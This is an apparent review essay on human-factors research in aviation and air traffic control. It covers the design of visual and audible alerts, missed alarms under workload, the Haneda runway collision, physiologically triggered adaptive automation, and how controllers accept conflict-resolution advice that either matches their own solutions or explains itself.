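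The split cannot establish that understanding the flash improved detection, because the controllers sorted themselves into the two groups after the event. Detecting more alerts may instead have led them to understand the flash. A controller who sees a flash and then finds a blinking label may connect the two, and after two or three times the meaning is obvious, whereas a controller who finds nothing has no reason to think the flash is useful.

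The two groups may also have differed from the start. Saint-Lot and colleagues write that the flash made no difference to those who did not understand it. If so, that group detected about 47 percent in both scenarios, and the other group must have detected about 69 percent without the flash to give the overall average of 57.9. The response times are also consistent with an earlier difference. The controllers who understood the flash were faster across the two scenarios combined, and adding the flash did not reliably change the gap between the groups. Better or less overloaded controllers may have been quicker both to notice the alerts and to work out what the flash meant.

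Saint-Lot and colleagues overstate the flash's benefit when they write that it cut the first group's response time by a factor of 2.6 compared with the scenario without it. That number is the ratio between the two groups' response times in the scenario with the flash, 9.5 and 3.6 seconds. An improvement that large in only one group would also be hard to reconcile with their finding that the flash changed response times about equally in both.

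Explaining the flash to a randomly chosen half of the controllers before they start would be a simple way to settle the question. It would also make the test more realistic, since no control center would install such an alert without telling its staff. No such experiment seems to have appeared by late 2026, nor any report of the flash in operational use.

### A log of changes that helped only people with nothing else to do

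A tool can also take up attention without flashing or moving. CHEX (Change History Explicit) is a table beside a radar screen that lists every change in an aircraft's behavior or status, with the time and the aircraft's identity. Harvey Smallman and Mark St. John developed it in the early 2000s to counter change blindness, the failure to notice that something in view has changed. Someone who misses a change on the radar can still find it in the table. In their tests, people with CHEX were faster and missed fewer changes than people with any of the other aids, but their only task was to look for changes.

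Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting dynamic change detection*, tested CHEX in a simulation of air defense on a Canadian frigate. Their first experiment had 51 students, 25 with CHEX and 26 without. The students had to classify aircraft as hostile, uncertain or harmless, judge how soon each hostile one would reach the ship, and shoot it down. They also had to notice when an aircraft that had seemed harmless or uncertain turned hostile, which happened 128 times in about an hour.

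In the second experiment, 39 students used the same simulation but had only one task, pressing a button whenever an aircraft turned hostile. Nineteen of them had CHEX.

| Effect of adding CHEX | Several tasks at once | Only looking for changes |
|---|---|---|
| Missed changes | No reliable effect (14.9% with, 13.2% without) | Far fewer |
| Speed of detection | No reliable effect | Faster |
| Rated mental load, out of 10 | Up from 6.3 to 7.2 | Down from 7.2 to 6.0 |
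| Hits on the ship | More | Not part of the task |
| Share of time spent looking at the table | 2.4% | 11.5% |

The benefit disappeared under the added load, and the eye-tracking data give some idea of why. With several tasks to do, students who had CHEX more often looked straight at a changed aircraft, or at its entry in the table, and still failed to act on it. The table could help people who had looked in the wrong place, but these students lacked the time or attention to make sense of what they saw. The table made this harder because it listed 33 changes in each four-minute scenario and did not mark which eight were critical.

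The table did a surprising amount of harm, given that the students looked at it for only about six seconds per scenario. Vallières and colleagues suggest that merely deciding whether to consult it used up attention. The table also made the radar picture smaller for the students who had it. Vallières and colleagues consider that difference negligible, but they could have tested this with a third group given an empty panel of the same size.

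The two experiments differed in more than load. In the second, the computer worked out the threat level of each aircraft, and the table grayed out changes that the student had already reported, which must have made it easier to read. The first experiment also measured detection less precisely. A change counted as detected if the student did anything with the aircraft within 15 seconds, for whatever reason, so some "detected" changes had gone unnoticed. This could have hidden a small benefit of CHEX, but it cannot explain why the ship took more hits.

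Vallières and colleagues recommend sorting the changes by importance and marking them on the radar, where people are already looking, and give the alert designs from 2014 as an example. The moving box also supports this approach, but this kind of alert marks one event at a time, and someone has to decide which events to mark.

All four studies come from overlapping groups of authors in Toulouse and Quebec, and three used the same simulation. Independent tests with other radar displays would strengthen the case for the moving box.

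### When alerts come too often

An alert that works twenty times in an afternoon may not work after a year. One possible reason is habituation, in which people respond less to a signal as it is repeated. Another is distrust, which develops when people receive many false or pointless alerts and learn that they can ignore them. Varying the look of an alert might slow habituation, and Saint-Lot and colleagues propose altering the flash slightly each time. This would not reduce distrust, which calls for fewer unnecessary alerts.

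None of the experiments lasted long enough to measure either. The controllers who tested Red Alert saw only six flashes. The closest evidence on use over time comes from the CHEX study, where busy students used the table about as little at the end of the hour as at the beginning. They seem to have lacked time for it from the start.

Li, Li and Lyu (2025), in *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, used a much higher rate of warnings. Twenty-six students in Hong Kong watched a 50-minute recording of simulated air traffic and counted aircraft. They also had to record the kind of each of 189 warnings, which appeared for 10 seconds each in a separate part of the screen. Together, they failed to do this correctly for about 11 percent of the warnings shown. In 328 cases they never looked at the warning, in 109 they looked but recorded nothing, and in 95 they recorded the wrong kind. A more conspicuous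 alert could have helped when students never looked at the warning, but hardly in the other cases.

Students missed more warnings when one came directly after another, and the increase was greatest for warnings they had looked at. This looks more like overload than habituation, since the students may still have been dealing with the previous warning. Li and colleagues ran statistical tests only on the eye measurements, so the pattern in misses is tentative.

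Many alerts in real control rooms require no action. Li and colleagues cite an American study from 2008 in which 44 percent of conflict alerts and 61 percent of low-altitude warnings needed no intervention. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) describes a survey in which 19 of 26 controllers said that false conflict alerts had increased their workload, and 10 said that they had become less aware of the traffic situation. These are the controllers' own impressions, but they suggest that a false alert causes problems even when the controller recognizes it as false.

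On January 2, 2024, an Airbus A350 landing at Tokyo's Haneda airport collided with a Coast Guard aircraft that had stopped on the runway. Five of the six people in the Coast Guard aircraft died, while all 379 on the Airbus escaped. The tower had a warning system that turns the runway yellow on the controllers' monitors and changes the color of the aircraft labels when two aircraft are about to occupy the same runway. The Japan Transport Safety Board (2024) found in its interim report that the system was working and displayed the warning for 68 seconds, up to the moment of the collision.

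None of the three controllers whose accounts appear in the report remembered seeing the warning. All three had stopped relying on the system long before, because it often gave warnings when no aircraft were in conflict. One of them did not normally expect to do anything even after seeing a warning. The tower had no rules for responding to the warnings, no training on them and no material explaining how they worked.

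The tower controller was also busy, with five aircraft under control and others nearby. Shortly before the collision, a colleague in the radar control facility saw on a display that the Coast Guard aircraft seemed to be entering the runway, and asked over an open line what was happening with the Airbus. The question did not alert the tower controller either. Attentional tunneling may therefore have contributed, but the controllers' accounts make learned disregard at least as plausible. Every alert in the LABY experiments was genuine, so they provide no evidence about learned disregard.

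As Nordot reported, no rule had required controllers to watch the display constantly, and within days of the accident the transport minister announced that staff would do so. A government panel later proposed adding a sound in case a controller overlooked the warning, according to ABC News' *Japanese government panel proposes air traffic control measures to boost safety*. The military-run tower at New Chitose, the airport the Airbus had flown from, had already been using a similar system, with three levels of sound, since 2013.

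By September 2026, while the accident investigation was still open, Japan had strengthened the controllers' alert systems at its eight major airports, according to ICAO's *Updates of Measures to Prevent Runway Incursions in Response to the Accident* (2026). It is not yet known whether controllers now respond to more of the warnings. A sound can alert a controller who is looking out of the window at the runway and would miss a yellow strip on a monitor, but it will also interrupt them for unnecessary warnings unless the number of those also falls.

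## Cockpit alarms that pilots miss, and systems that detect the lapse

Busy pilots also miss sounds, even though a sound can reach people wherever they are looking. *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit* reports a 2014 experiment in which 28 general aviation pilots each made two landings in a flight simulator, with an audible alert during both. Every pilot noticed the alert on the landing where nothing else was wrong. On the other landing, the pilots also had to deal with windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can force an aircraft down near the runway, and 11 of them did not report the alert or react to it properly.

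The order of the landings may have mattered. Three of the 11 pilots had already heard the alert on the calm landing, while the other eight first encountered it in the windshear. If half the pilots flew each order, a gap this large would occur by chance about 12 percent of the time. The paper recommends training pilots on such cases, but this gap is weak evidence for that recommendation.

### How experimenters make people miss alarms

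A single missed alert gives researchers little data, so other experiments used tasks in which people missed many. Giraudet, St-Louis and colleagues (2015), in *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?*, showed 15 students 400 short clips of a cockpit display and asked each time whether the aircraft could land. In the easy clips, the answer depended only on the position of two moving cursors. In the hard ones, the students also had to allow for heading, magnetic deviation and wind, which changed how far off center the cursors could be. A tone sounded during every clip, and the students had to report the one in five that was slightly higher in pitch.

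The students missed 21.7 percent of these alarms in the easy clips and 31.9 percent in the hard ones. When they had no landing decisions to make, they missed only 3.0 percent. Giraudet and colleagues advise caution with that comparison, because in the main task the students had two seconds to answer the landing question and then report the alarm. The ten-point gap between easy and hard clips is a safer estimate of the effect of load. In the hard clips, correct landing decisions also fell from 96 to 90 percent, and detection of a red circle that served as a visual alarm fell from 88 to 75 percent.

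In *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2016) tested twenty students in the LABY radar simulation, using two easily distinguished tones an octave apart. The students missed 28.8 percent of the alarms while guiding one aircraft and 46.2 percent while guiding two. Adding stationary aircraft to the screen made no difference, so the number of decisions seems to have mattered more than visual clutter.

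*High Rate of Inattentional Deafness in Simulated Air Traffic Control Tasks* (Giraudet, Imbert and colleagues, 2015) appears to describe the same experiment and reports the effect on the other tasks. The students guided two aircraft as accurately as one, but with two they took 5.5 seconds instead of 4.0 to respond to an instruction and noticed 47 percent of the visual alerts instead of 62 percent. The second aircraft always appeared halfway through a run, so fatigue may explain some of the difference.

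None of these rates measures how often controllers miss real alarms. In an earlier LABY experiment, *Inattentional Deafness in Simulated Air Traffic Control Tasks* (2014), participants missed only 4.6 percent of the alarms. The researchers then made the task harder to bring the miss rate close to half, so that they could compare missed alarms with heard ones.

Some misses may also come from confusing one sound with another. In *Busy and confused?*, 60 participants listened for a target tone during a simulated aviation task that used one, two or three different tones. Without any mental load, they missed about 1 percent of the targets when there were one or two tones, but 24 percent when there were three. With so little else to do, they had probably heard the target but failed to recognize it. With three tones and a high mental load, they missed 69 percent. Cockpits have many different alarms,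 so reducing their number or making them more distinct might help even if crews stay just as busy.

Pilots also missed many alarms in more realistic flights. In *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms* (2019), 13 pilots in a motion simulator missed 57.7 percent of the alarms in the harder of two scenarios. In *A pBCI to Predict Attentional Error Before it Happens*, ten volunteers flying a real aircraft missed 36 percent. The alarm in the real aircraft required only a button press, so the pilots had less reason to listen for it than for a real warning.

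### Where the sound gets lost

Two electrical brain responses help to locate the failure. The N100 comes from the hearing areas about a tenth of a second after a sound. The P300, which researchers also recorded in the test of the moving box, comes later. In the experiment with the landing clips, load did not change the N100, but the P300 fell from 6.1 microvolts when the students had no other task to 1.6 in the easy clips and −0.8 in the hard ones. Giraudet and colleagues concluded that the students' brains had registered the alarms normally and that load had interfered later, when attention turns to the sound.

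However, those averages mix heard and missed alarms, so the P300 would have shrunk simply because the students missed more alarms. *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms* compares the two directly and reports that both responses were weaker when pilots missed an alarm. The recordings from the real aircraft also showed effects at both stages, so part of the loss in actual flying probably occurs at the early stage.

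The 13 simulator pilots had taken tests of working memory and visual dominance, the tendency to favor sight over hearing when the two compete. Only visual dominance predicted how many alarms they missed in the hard scenario. Thirteen people are too few to rule out a role for memory, but the result offers little support for proposals such as the one in *Improving auditory alarm sensitivity during simulated aeronautical decision-making*, which combines memory training with brain stimulation.

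If the early response to the sound is weak, a different sound might help. *Rough Auditory Alarms Mitigate Inattentional Deafness During Piloting-Like Task* (2026) reports a benefit from rough alarms, which fluctuate rapidly in loudness, as a scream does. Airlines could adopt such alarms without putting sensors on anyone. But pilots already complain that alarms are aggressive, and some react by looking for a way to silence the noise.

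### Showing the pilot what to do

Pilots who notice an alarm still have to work out what it requires. When an aircraft is about to hit the ground, a voice calls "Pull up" and the same words flash in red on the primary flight display. The pilot then has a few seconds to pull back the stick and apply full thrust. In *Mirror neuron based alerts for Control Flight Into Terrain avoidance*, Causse, Phan and colleagues (2012) replaced the words with a short video of an animated figure making these movements.

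Three pilots from a local flying club, with an average of 53 hours' experience, flew ten landings each in an Airbus A320 simulator, in rain and strong crosswinds. They also had to count red dots on another screen. Each pilot received the text alert once and the video once, on the third and tenth landings. They began the maneuver an average of 7.60 seconds after the text and 1.27 seconds after the video.

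Dehais and colleagues wrote in *Momentary lapse of control* that the video could halve the response time. The reported drop is much larger, but it is based on six responses, and Causse and colleagues did not run a statistical test. They also removed the spoken instruction that pilots normally get, to imitate a pilot who does not hear it, so they compared the video only with a small piece of text.

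Causse and colleagues attributed the effect to mirror neurons, cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. On this account, seeing someone pull the stick prepares the pilot's brain to do the same, without the pilot having to read anything. The experiment did not measure brain activity, and the video may have been easier to see.

Fabre, Jahanpour and Causse (2020) separated these explanations in *Human Mirror Neuron System Based Alarms in the Cockpit* by adding a third alert that showed the same words in much larger type. They tested 25 private pilots on a simulated cruise flight, again without the voice. The pilots also had to ignore decoys in the same three formats, which showed the word "Jump" or a video of a jump.

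| Alert | Average response time | Wrong responses to the matching decoy, out of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Current text | 2.89 seconds | 11 |
| Enlarged text | 1.47 seconds | 1 |
| Video | 1.60 seconds | 0 |

Pilots responded no faster to the video than to the large text. Both filled about 30 percent of the display, compared with 0.5 percent for the current text, so size is the simplest explanation for the improvement. A larger alert may also be easier to read correctly, since the decoys showed that pilots sometimes pulled the stick after misreading the small word or without reading it.

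The brain recordings give little support to the mirror-neuron account. A comparison of all three alerts found no reliable difference. A second, exploratory analysis left out the current text and found a stronger response to the video than to the large text over the areas that control movement. Fabre and colleagues call for a replication and suggest that a video might have an advantage under severe stress, when reading becomes harder. Their pilots were calm and knew that alerts would keep coming, so that question is still open.

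A display can also show pilots which settings to use. If an aircraft loses its airspeed readings, as Air France flight 447 did, the crew must switch off the automation and set the engine thrust and pitch (the angle of the nose) from a table. In an A320, the pitch is on the primary flight display, but the thrust is on a screen in the middle of the cockpit. Fabre, Braca and colleagues, in *A New Interface To Cope With Unreliable Airspeed Indications*, tested Sycopaero, an interface that adds a second thrust gauge to the primary flight display. It also marks the right pitch and thrust for each phase of flight and crosses out the faulty airspeed.

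Twenty professional pilots and two students who had just finished training flew the same scenario twice, once with Sycopaero and once without. Half of them started with Sycopaero. In each flight, birds destroyed the airspeed sensors just after take-off, and the pilot had to return to the airport by instruments.

| Average over the flight | Without Sycopaero | With Sycopaero |
|---|---|---|
| Rated workload (total questionnaire score) | 47.0 | 32.2 |
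| Speed | 148.9 knots | 149.4 knots |
| Variation in speed (standard deviation) | 9.7 knots | 9.2 knots |
| Share of time looking at the central screen | 5.0% | 1.1% |
| Share of time looking at the pitch and thrust area of the main display | 29.8% | 37.3% |

The pilots found the flight much easier with Sycopaero but did not control their speed any better, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The paper concludes that Sycopaero also improved monitoring, but the eye tracker recorded pilots looking at the thrust gauge in its convenient new place, which does not show that they monitored well. The trial had no second task to show whether they had attention to spare for an alarm. The experimenter, acting as copilot, announced the failure and read out the settings, so the trial did not test whether pilots would notice the problem themselves.

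### A loop from sensor to intervention

Larger text and better-placed gauges stay on the display whether or not the pilot is attentive. Other researchers want the interface to change only when the operator has a lapse. In their systems, sensors measure signals from the operator, and software classifies these as normal or as a sign of trouble. When the signs pass a threshold, the software changes the display or the automation. The sensors keep measuring so that the software can reverse the change once the operator has recovered.

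How well this works depends first on what the sensors can detect and how soon:

| Signal | What it can indicate | Typical delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Which display the operator is looking at, and how widely they scan | Under a second for one glance, several seconds for a pattern | People can look at something without noticing it |
| Heart rate | Stress and effort | Several seconds, or a minute or more for its variability | Emotion and movement affect it too |
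| EEG (electrical brain activity) | The response to a single sound, or the level of workload or drowsiness | About half a second for a sound, several seconds or more for workload | Weak signal that movement easily disturbs |
| Near-infrared imaging | Changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain, which follow mental effort | Several seconds, because blood flow reacts slowly | Too slow to catch the response to one alarm |

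Researchers try to classify workload more often than any other state. *One size does not fit all* describes software that continuously estimates workload from the last 12 seconds of physiological data, although using the estimate to trigger automation was still only theoretical. Results can be much worse in realistic missions than in simple tasks. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* cites a study of 14 F-16 pilots in a simulator, in which brain, heart and skin measures together explained only 2.2 percent of the variation in the workload the pilots reported. This was a hard test because the parts of the mission differed only modestly in difficulty.

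A system designed to detect overload may also miss lapses of attention. Pupils usually widen when people work harder, yet Causse and colleagues found that the LABY students' pupils were smaller just before alarms they missed than before alarms they reported. The researchers interpret this as a momentary lapse of sustained attention. If they are right, high load makes lapses more likely, but the lapse itself can look like a drop in effort.

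Designers must also decide which lapses are worth detecting. *Degraded States of Engagement in Air Traffic Control* (Migliorini, Imbert and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 150 French controllers about seven states of poor attention. The controllers reported mind wandering most often but thought it had the least effect on safety. They worried more about failing to see something on the screen, and they associated missed sounds mainly with poorer cooperation. The survey may understate the problem of missed alarms, because controllers can't report alarms they never learned they had missed.

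### Student controllers with EEG caps

Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, tested a system that calculated an index of mental workload from the EEG and switched on extra support whenever the index passed a threshold. The support otherwise stayed off so that users would not have too little to do. Twelve student air traffic controllers handled traffic with and without the system in a realistic simulator at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. The support came on mostly when traffic was demanding, and the students' workload was lower with the system than without it.

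The trial showed that such a loop can run during realistic work and switch on at sensible moments. Whether the EEG was necessary is less clear, because the trial only compared support with no support, and a rule based on the number of aircraft might have switched the support on at much the same times. To test whether the EEG mattered, researchers would need to give some controllers the same help on a schedule unrelated to their own brain activity. *Closed-loop cognitive state control* cites a precedent, a 2024 randomized trial of brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, as the clearest proof that responding to the patient's state adds something to the treatment itself.

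Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019) addressed the opposite problem, too little involvement, in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*. They used EEG and eye tracking to follow the vigilance of 14 professional controllers working with a highly automated interface. When vigilance dropped, the system changed the level of automation to involve the controller more. Controllers stayed more engaged when the system was on than when it was off. Neither trial measured whether its system made people notice alarms they would otherwise have missed.

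Detecting a missed alarm is harder than detecting heavy traffic. Software could tell missed alarms from heard ones with 72.2 percent accuracy using the 13 simulator pilots' brain responses. In the real aircraft, researchers' best method for predicting a miss from data recorded in the three seconds before the alarm was right 66.9 percent of the time. The pilots had heard 64 percent of the alarms, so if that score counts all alarms equally, a program that always predicted "heard" would have done almost as well.

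Since then, sensors and design principles have advanced more than trials of complete systems. *Recent Progress in In-Ear EEG Technology and Its Emerging Real-World Applications* describes an earpiece that distinguished alert from drowsy drivers with 88.3 percent accuracy in a simulator, slightly better than electrodes on the scalp. An earpiece would be much easier to wear at work than an electrode cap, but this one was tested on drowsiness, which builds up over minutes, and a pilot can miss an alarm in a moment. *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts* finds that motion, equipment and cockpit constraints still limit the use of physiological sensors in flight.

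Vogl, of a US Army aeromedical laboratory, argued in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* (November 2026) that detecting a change in an operator does not establish what the change means or whether automation should step in. He proposed requiring each stage, from sensing to forecasting, to meet its own standard of evidence before the system acts.

### Ninety percent accurate and usually wrong

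Even a good detector produces mostly false triggers if lapses are rare. Suppose a pilot has a lapse in 1 percent of minutes, and a system checks once a minute. It detects 90 percent of lapses (its sensitivity) and correctly does not trigger in 90 percent of normal minutes (its specificity). In 10,000 minutes of flying, the system detects 90 of the 100 lapses, but it also triggers in 990 of the 9,900 normal minutes. About 92 percent of its 1,080 triggers are therefore false.

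That means the pilot gets about six false triggers an hour and a correct one roughly every two hours. If each trigger blanks an instrument, the system will mostly hide information from pilots who are using it properly, and they will soon distrust the system. For even half the triggers to be correct at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to rise from 90 to about 99.1 percent.

Requiring two positive results in a row would cut the share of detections that are false to about 55 percent if errors in successive minutes were independent. Often they would not be, because a loose electrode or an unusual heart rhythm can cause errors for an hour. The system would also detect fewer lapses and detect them later.

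Checking only when it matters helps much more. Suppose the system makes a judgment only when an alarm sounds, and pilots miss 36 percent of alarms, as they did in the real aircraft. The table shows the share of false triggers in each case, for a detector with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity and for one with 66.9 percent, the best result from that flight:

| Sensitivity and specificity | Checking every minute (lapses in 1%) | Checking only at alarms (36% missed) |
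|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% false | 16% false |
| 66.9% | 98% false | 47% false |

Pilots probably miss far fewer than 36 percent of real alarms, so the right-hand column is optimistic. It still shows that the timing of a check can matter more than the quality of the sensor.

The harm from a false trigger also depends on the response it sets off. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* recommends using the least intrusive response that works. Weak evidence of a problem would justify only further monitoring, moderate evidence a simpler display, and strong evidence of serious danger a transfer of tasks. *Spatial–Temporal EEG Imaging for Dual-Loop Neuro-Adaptive Simulation* proposes gentle touch cues, and a signal that shows a colleague whether this is a good moment to speak. A pilot who had heard the alarm would lose little from an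 unnecessary tap on the wrist. By the framework's standard, removing information should require strong evidence of serious danger, and a detector that is right two times in three should not trigger it.

The simplest detector is a timer, which needs no sensors on the pilot. If the pilot has not taken the action an alarm calls for within a set time, the system can repeat the alarm in a stronger form. This method cannot distinguish a pilot who missed the alarm from one who is still thinking or who disagrees, but it costs almost nothing and would often be enough for a fuel warning with minutes to spare. Brain signals could offer an advantage when the aircraft is seconds from hitting the ground, because the absence of a brain response to the sound shows up within about half a second, before enough time has passed to infer from inaction that the pilot will not react.

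## Advice that matches the controller's own solution or explains itself

An air traffic controller who clicks "reject" on a piece of advice has clearly seen it, whereas a pilot who does not respond to an alarm may not have noticed it. According to Westin's doctoral thesis, *Strategic Conformance* (2017), such rejections have thwarted several attempts to introduce software that proposes ways of keeping aircraft apart.

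One suspected cause is that the software and the controller solve problems differently. A program may look for the shortest route, while a controller uses rules of thumb that leave a comfortable margin. Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn use the term "strategic conformance" for how closely an aid's apparent way of solving a problem resembles its user's. Designers can try to increase this conformance, or leave the advice as it is and explain it.

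### The controller's own solution in disguise

Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested advice that matches the controller's own solution in a European project called MUFASA, and published the main experiment in 2014. They used recordings, so they did not have to build software that imitates a controller's reasoning. Sixteen people from the Shannon control center in Ireland took part. Twelve controlled en-route traffic, three were finishing their training for it, and one worked in the tower.

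1. In the first week, each of them solved four traffic conflicts four times without help. The researchers rotated the airspace and renamed the waypoints so that the repeats looked new.
2. Over the next two weeks, the researchers turned the recorded solutions into advice.
3. In the fourth week, the same people met the same conflicts again with what they believed was an automated aid. Half of the advice was the controller's own earlier solution. The other half came from a colleague who had solved the conflict in a different but workable way, for instance by turning the other aircraft.

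Each run lasted two minutes, with traffic moving at four times its real speed. The controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject the advice. The researchers had told the controllers that the advice would always resolve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way. In the debriefing, the controllers said they had not recognized their own solutions.

| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
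|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement (standard deviations from the average) | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

All three differences were statistically significant (p = 0.005, 0.001 and 0.007). The number of trials is unclear. The percentages are based on 512 pieces of advice, or 32 per controller, but the procedure describes only 16 runs with advice for each controller. Perhaps each controller completed the set twice, once with each version of the aid. One version needed the controller's approval, and the other carried out its advice after 15 seconds unless the controller vetoed it. Westin found no difference between the versions and pooled their results.

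Surprisingly, controllers rejected 64 of the 256 solutions that had been their own. TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*, gives the number of rejections as 61.

### Heavy traffic or an obvious answer

The experiment also varied traffic load. Two of the conflicts were in heavy traffic (8 to 14 aircraft in the sector) and two in light traffic (3 to 8). The controllers rated the heavy scenarios as much more difficult. They accepted 74.6 percent of the advice in heavy traffic and 57.0 percent in light traffic, so load changed acceptance almost as much as the source of the solution did.

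Westin suspects that busy controllers did not fully evaluate the advice. In heavy traffic, the controllers' preference for their own solutions, as measured by agreement, was about half as strong as in light traffic, and they answered a little sooner. Both differences fit this explanation reasonably well, but neither was statistically reliable.

Differences between the conflicts are another possible explanation, because each conflict appeared at only one level of traffic. When the controllers worked without help, the same aircraft passed ahead of the other in 92 and 94 percent of their solutions to the two heavy-traffic conflicts, compared with only 63 and 77 percent for the light-traffic conflicts. The heavy-traffic conflicts seem to have had more obvious answers. A colleague's "different" solution to them would usually have led to the same outcome by other means, which makes it easier to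 accept. Showing every conflict in both light and heavy traffic would separate the two explanations.

The controllers also had to direct the other aircraft to their exit points, but Westin didn't compare how well they did this. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether familiar advice left them more time for the rest of their work.

### Does a controller have a style?

Controllers might reject their own solutions because they do not solve the same conflict the same way every time. Westin checked this using the unaided runs. He counted a controller as consistent on a conflict if at least three of the four solutions were alike, and concluded that controllers were consistent in their broad decisions but not in the details. In one conflict, only one controller in 16 was consistent down to the direction of the turn or speed change.

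Even the broad consistency is less than it seems. Someone who decided by flipping a coin which aircraft should pass ahead would have at least three matching results in 10 of the 16 possible sequences, and so would count as consistent 62.5 percent of the time. If most people prefer the same answer, the figure is higher still. The last column below shows what to expect if nobody had a personal style and everyone chose afresh each time with the same odds as the whole group:

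| Conflict | Traffic | Solutions with the more common aircraft ahead | Controllers counted as consistent | Expected without personal styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heavy | 92% | 94% | 97% |
| 2 | Light | 63% | 44% | 68% |
| 3 | Light | 77% | 81% | 81% |
| 4 | Heavy | 94% | 100% | 98% |

The controllers were no more consistent than a group without individual styles would be, so these figures are not evidence that such styles exist, though four attempts per conflict are too few to rule them out. In a later trial, all five experienced controllers were consistent in whether they moved one aircraft ahead of the other or behind it. Given that group's overall preferences, there is about a 30% chance that all five would be consistent even if none had an individual style.

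The contrasting solution came from a colleague and had to differ from the controller's own. If most controllers favor the same answer, a controller's own solution will usually be the common one, and the contrasting solution will more often be unusual. Some of the main result, the preference for "own" solutions, may therefore have been a preference for common ones. The researchers could have ruled this out by showing each solution equally often to controllers who had produced it and controllers who had not.

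Asking controllers how they work would not reliably show how they solve conflicts. Fourteen controllers and trainees had repeatedly solved a simulated conflict between two aircraft at right angles. In an online survey, they also saw a still picture of the conflict and described what they would do. Four said they would turn the first aircraft behind the second. Nobody said they would turn the second behind the first, although that had been the most common solution in the simulation among those that moved only one aircraft.

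Westin also tested whether controllers dislike advice from machines. The five experienced controllers received advice labeled "Human" in one session and "Automation" in the other. They accepted 19 of the 20 pieces of advice, so there were almost no rejections to explain. Afterward they slightly preferred the human adviser and thought its solutions were more like their own, although both advisers gave the same solutions. Two of the five said they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

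### When software has to find the style

A working product could not replay recorded solutions, because every traffic situation is new. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues, 2022) reports an attempt to generate the advice with machine learning. The project, MAHALO, involved 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom provided usable data. Each controller first solved six conflicts by hand, six times each.

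That was not enough data to train a separate model for each person. The researchers instead worked out each controller's "personal" advice themselves, from patterns in those solutions. They compared it with advice from a model trained on the group, and with "optimized" advice from a program that ignored the controllers' habits and tried to keep the aircraft apart with as little detour as possible. The controllers then rated their agreement with each kind of advice on two of the conflicts:

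| | Italy (18 controllers) | Sweden (14 controllers) |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict A | Optimized advice rated above personal and group advice | Personal and optimized advice rated above group advice |
| Conflict B | No overall difference | Personal and group advice rated above optimized advice |

Controllers responded faster to personal advice than to group advice in one of the four cases, Conflict A in Sweden. Workload ratings differed only for Conflict B in Italy, where they rose as the advice became less personal. Westin and colleagues conclude that personalization makes an advisory system more acceptable. The Swedish results support this better than the Italian ones. For Conflict A, Italian controllers rated the optimized advice as more like their own solutions than the personal advice, which was meant to match those solutions.

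The personal advice may have been a poor copy of the controllers' own solutions, because most of them had varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction, and how much room they left. The optimized advice also differed greatly between the two countries. In Italy it came early, used small turns and would have kept the aircraft about 7 nautical miles apart. In Sweden it came late and would have kept them more than 10 miles apart.

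Controllers whose own separation margins were close to those of the optimized advice mostly responded to it more favorably than the others did, and this similarity was the best clue to who would like the advice. That suggests advice could fit a controller in a much simpler way than by copying their whole way of working. However, Westin and colleagues noticed the pattern after the experiment and split the controllers into groups to explore it.

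### Showing the reasons

In this research, transparency means showing users what an aid is doing and why. A display might show the reasons for the aid's advice, the other options, or how uncertain its information is. Researchers hope that controllers will be more willing to accept an unfamiliar solution if they understand it.

Westin tested this with nine trainees in Sweden, using two versions of a display that draws a ring around the selected aircraft. In the simpler version, colored segments marked the headings that would lead to a conflict at the current speed. The fuller version showed conflicts at every speed the aircraft could fly, so the blocked areas became triangles whose shape also gave a clue to where the other aircraft was.

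The trainees accepted 13 of 18 pieces of advice with each display. Response times did not differ reliably, and nobody let two aircraft get too close. The trainees thought the fuller display made it easier to understand why the aid had suggested a solution, but also found it more cluttered. They agreed most with a *colleague's* solution shown on the fuller display, but the difference was not reliable. The fuller display may have drawn their attention to options they had not considered, or they may no longer have preferred their "own" solutions, which they had produced with the simpler display.

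Both versions showed constraints on the aircraft but did not explain particular pieces of advice, so the trainee had to work out why the aid recommended one solution over another. The trial is therefore a better test of a richer traffic display than of explanation.

Earlier experiments that Westin reviewed had mixed results. In two of them, people supervising a robotic ground vehicle trusted it more, without reporting a higher workload, when they saw more about its surroundings, its reasoning or its expected future state. In another, drivers who could see how well their automated car could cope took over sooner and more appropriately when it failed. But that experiment was one of a series by Tove Helldin in which transparency sometimes raised workload and slowed decisions. Airline pilots choosing an airport for a diverted flight trusted a decision aid more when it gave its reasons, but they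 did not accept its advice more often.

Trust and acceptance do not show whether people decided correctly. Ellen Bass and her colleagues measured accuracy more directly by asking people to judge the probability that two aircraft would conflict. In one study, showing people how close the aircraft were predicted to come did not improve these judgments. In a later study it did, but less than showing them the uncertainty in the other aircraft's speed and heading.

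MAHALO tested explanations attached to the advice. Controllers saw a line showing the proposed heading, the line plus the fuller display, or both plus a written explanation that included the planned distance between the aircraft. Transparency had no overall effect, though responses tended to be less favorable as controllers saw more. Once controllers knew the planned distance, they could compare it with the margin they preferred and adjust the advice if the two differed widely.

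Westin and colleagues sensibly conclude from this that a good explanation should make people accept good advice more often and bad advice less often, so acceptance alone is the wrong measure of its success. They add that controllers define "good" partly by their own preferences. A controller can therefore reject advice even when the explanation works perfectly.

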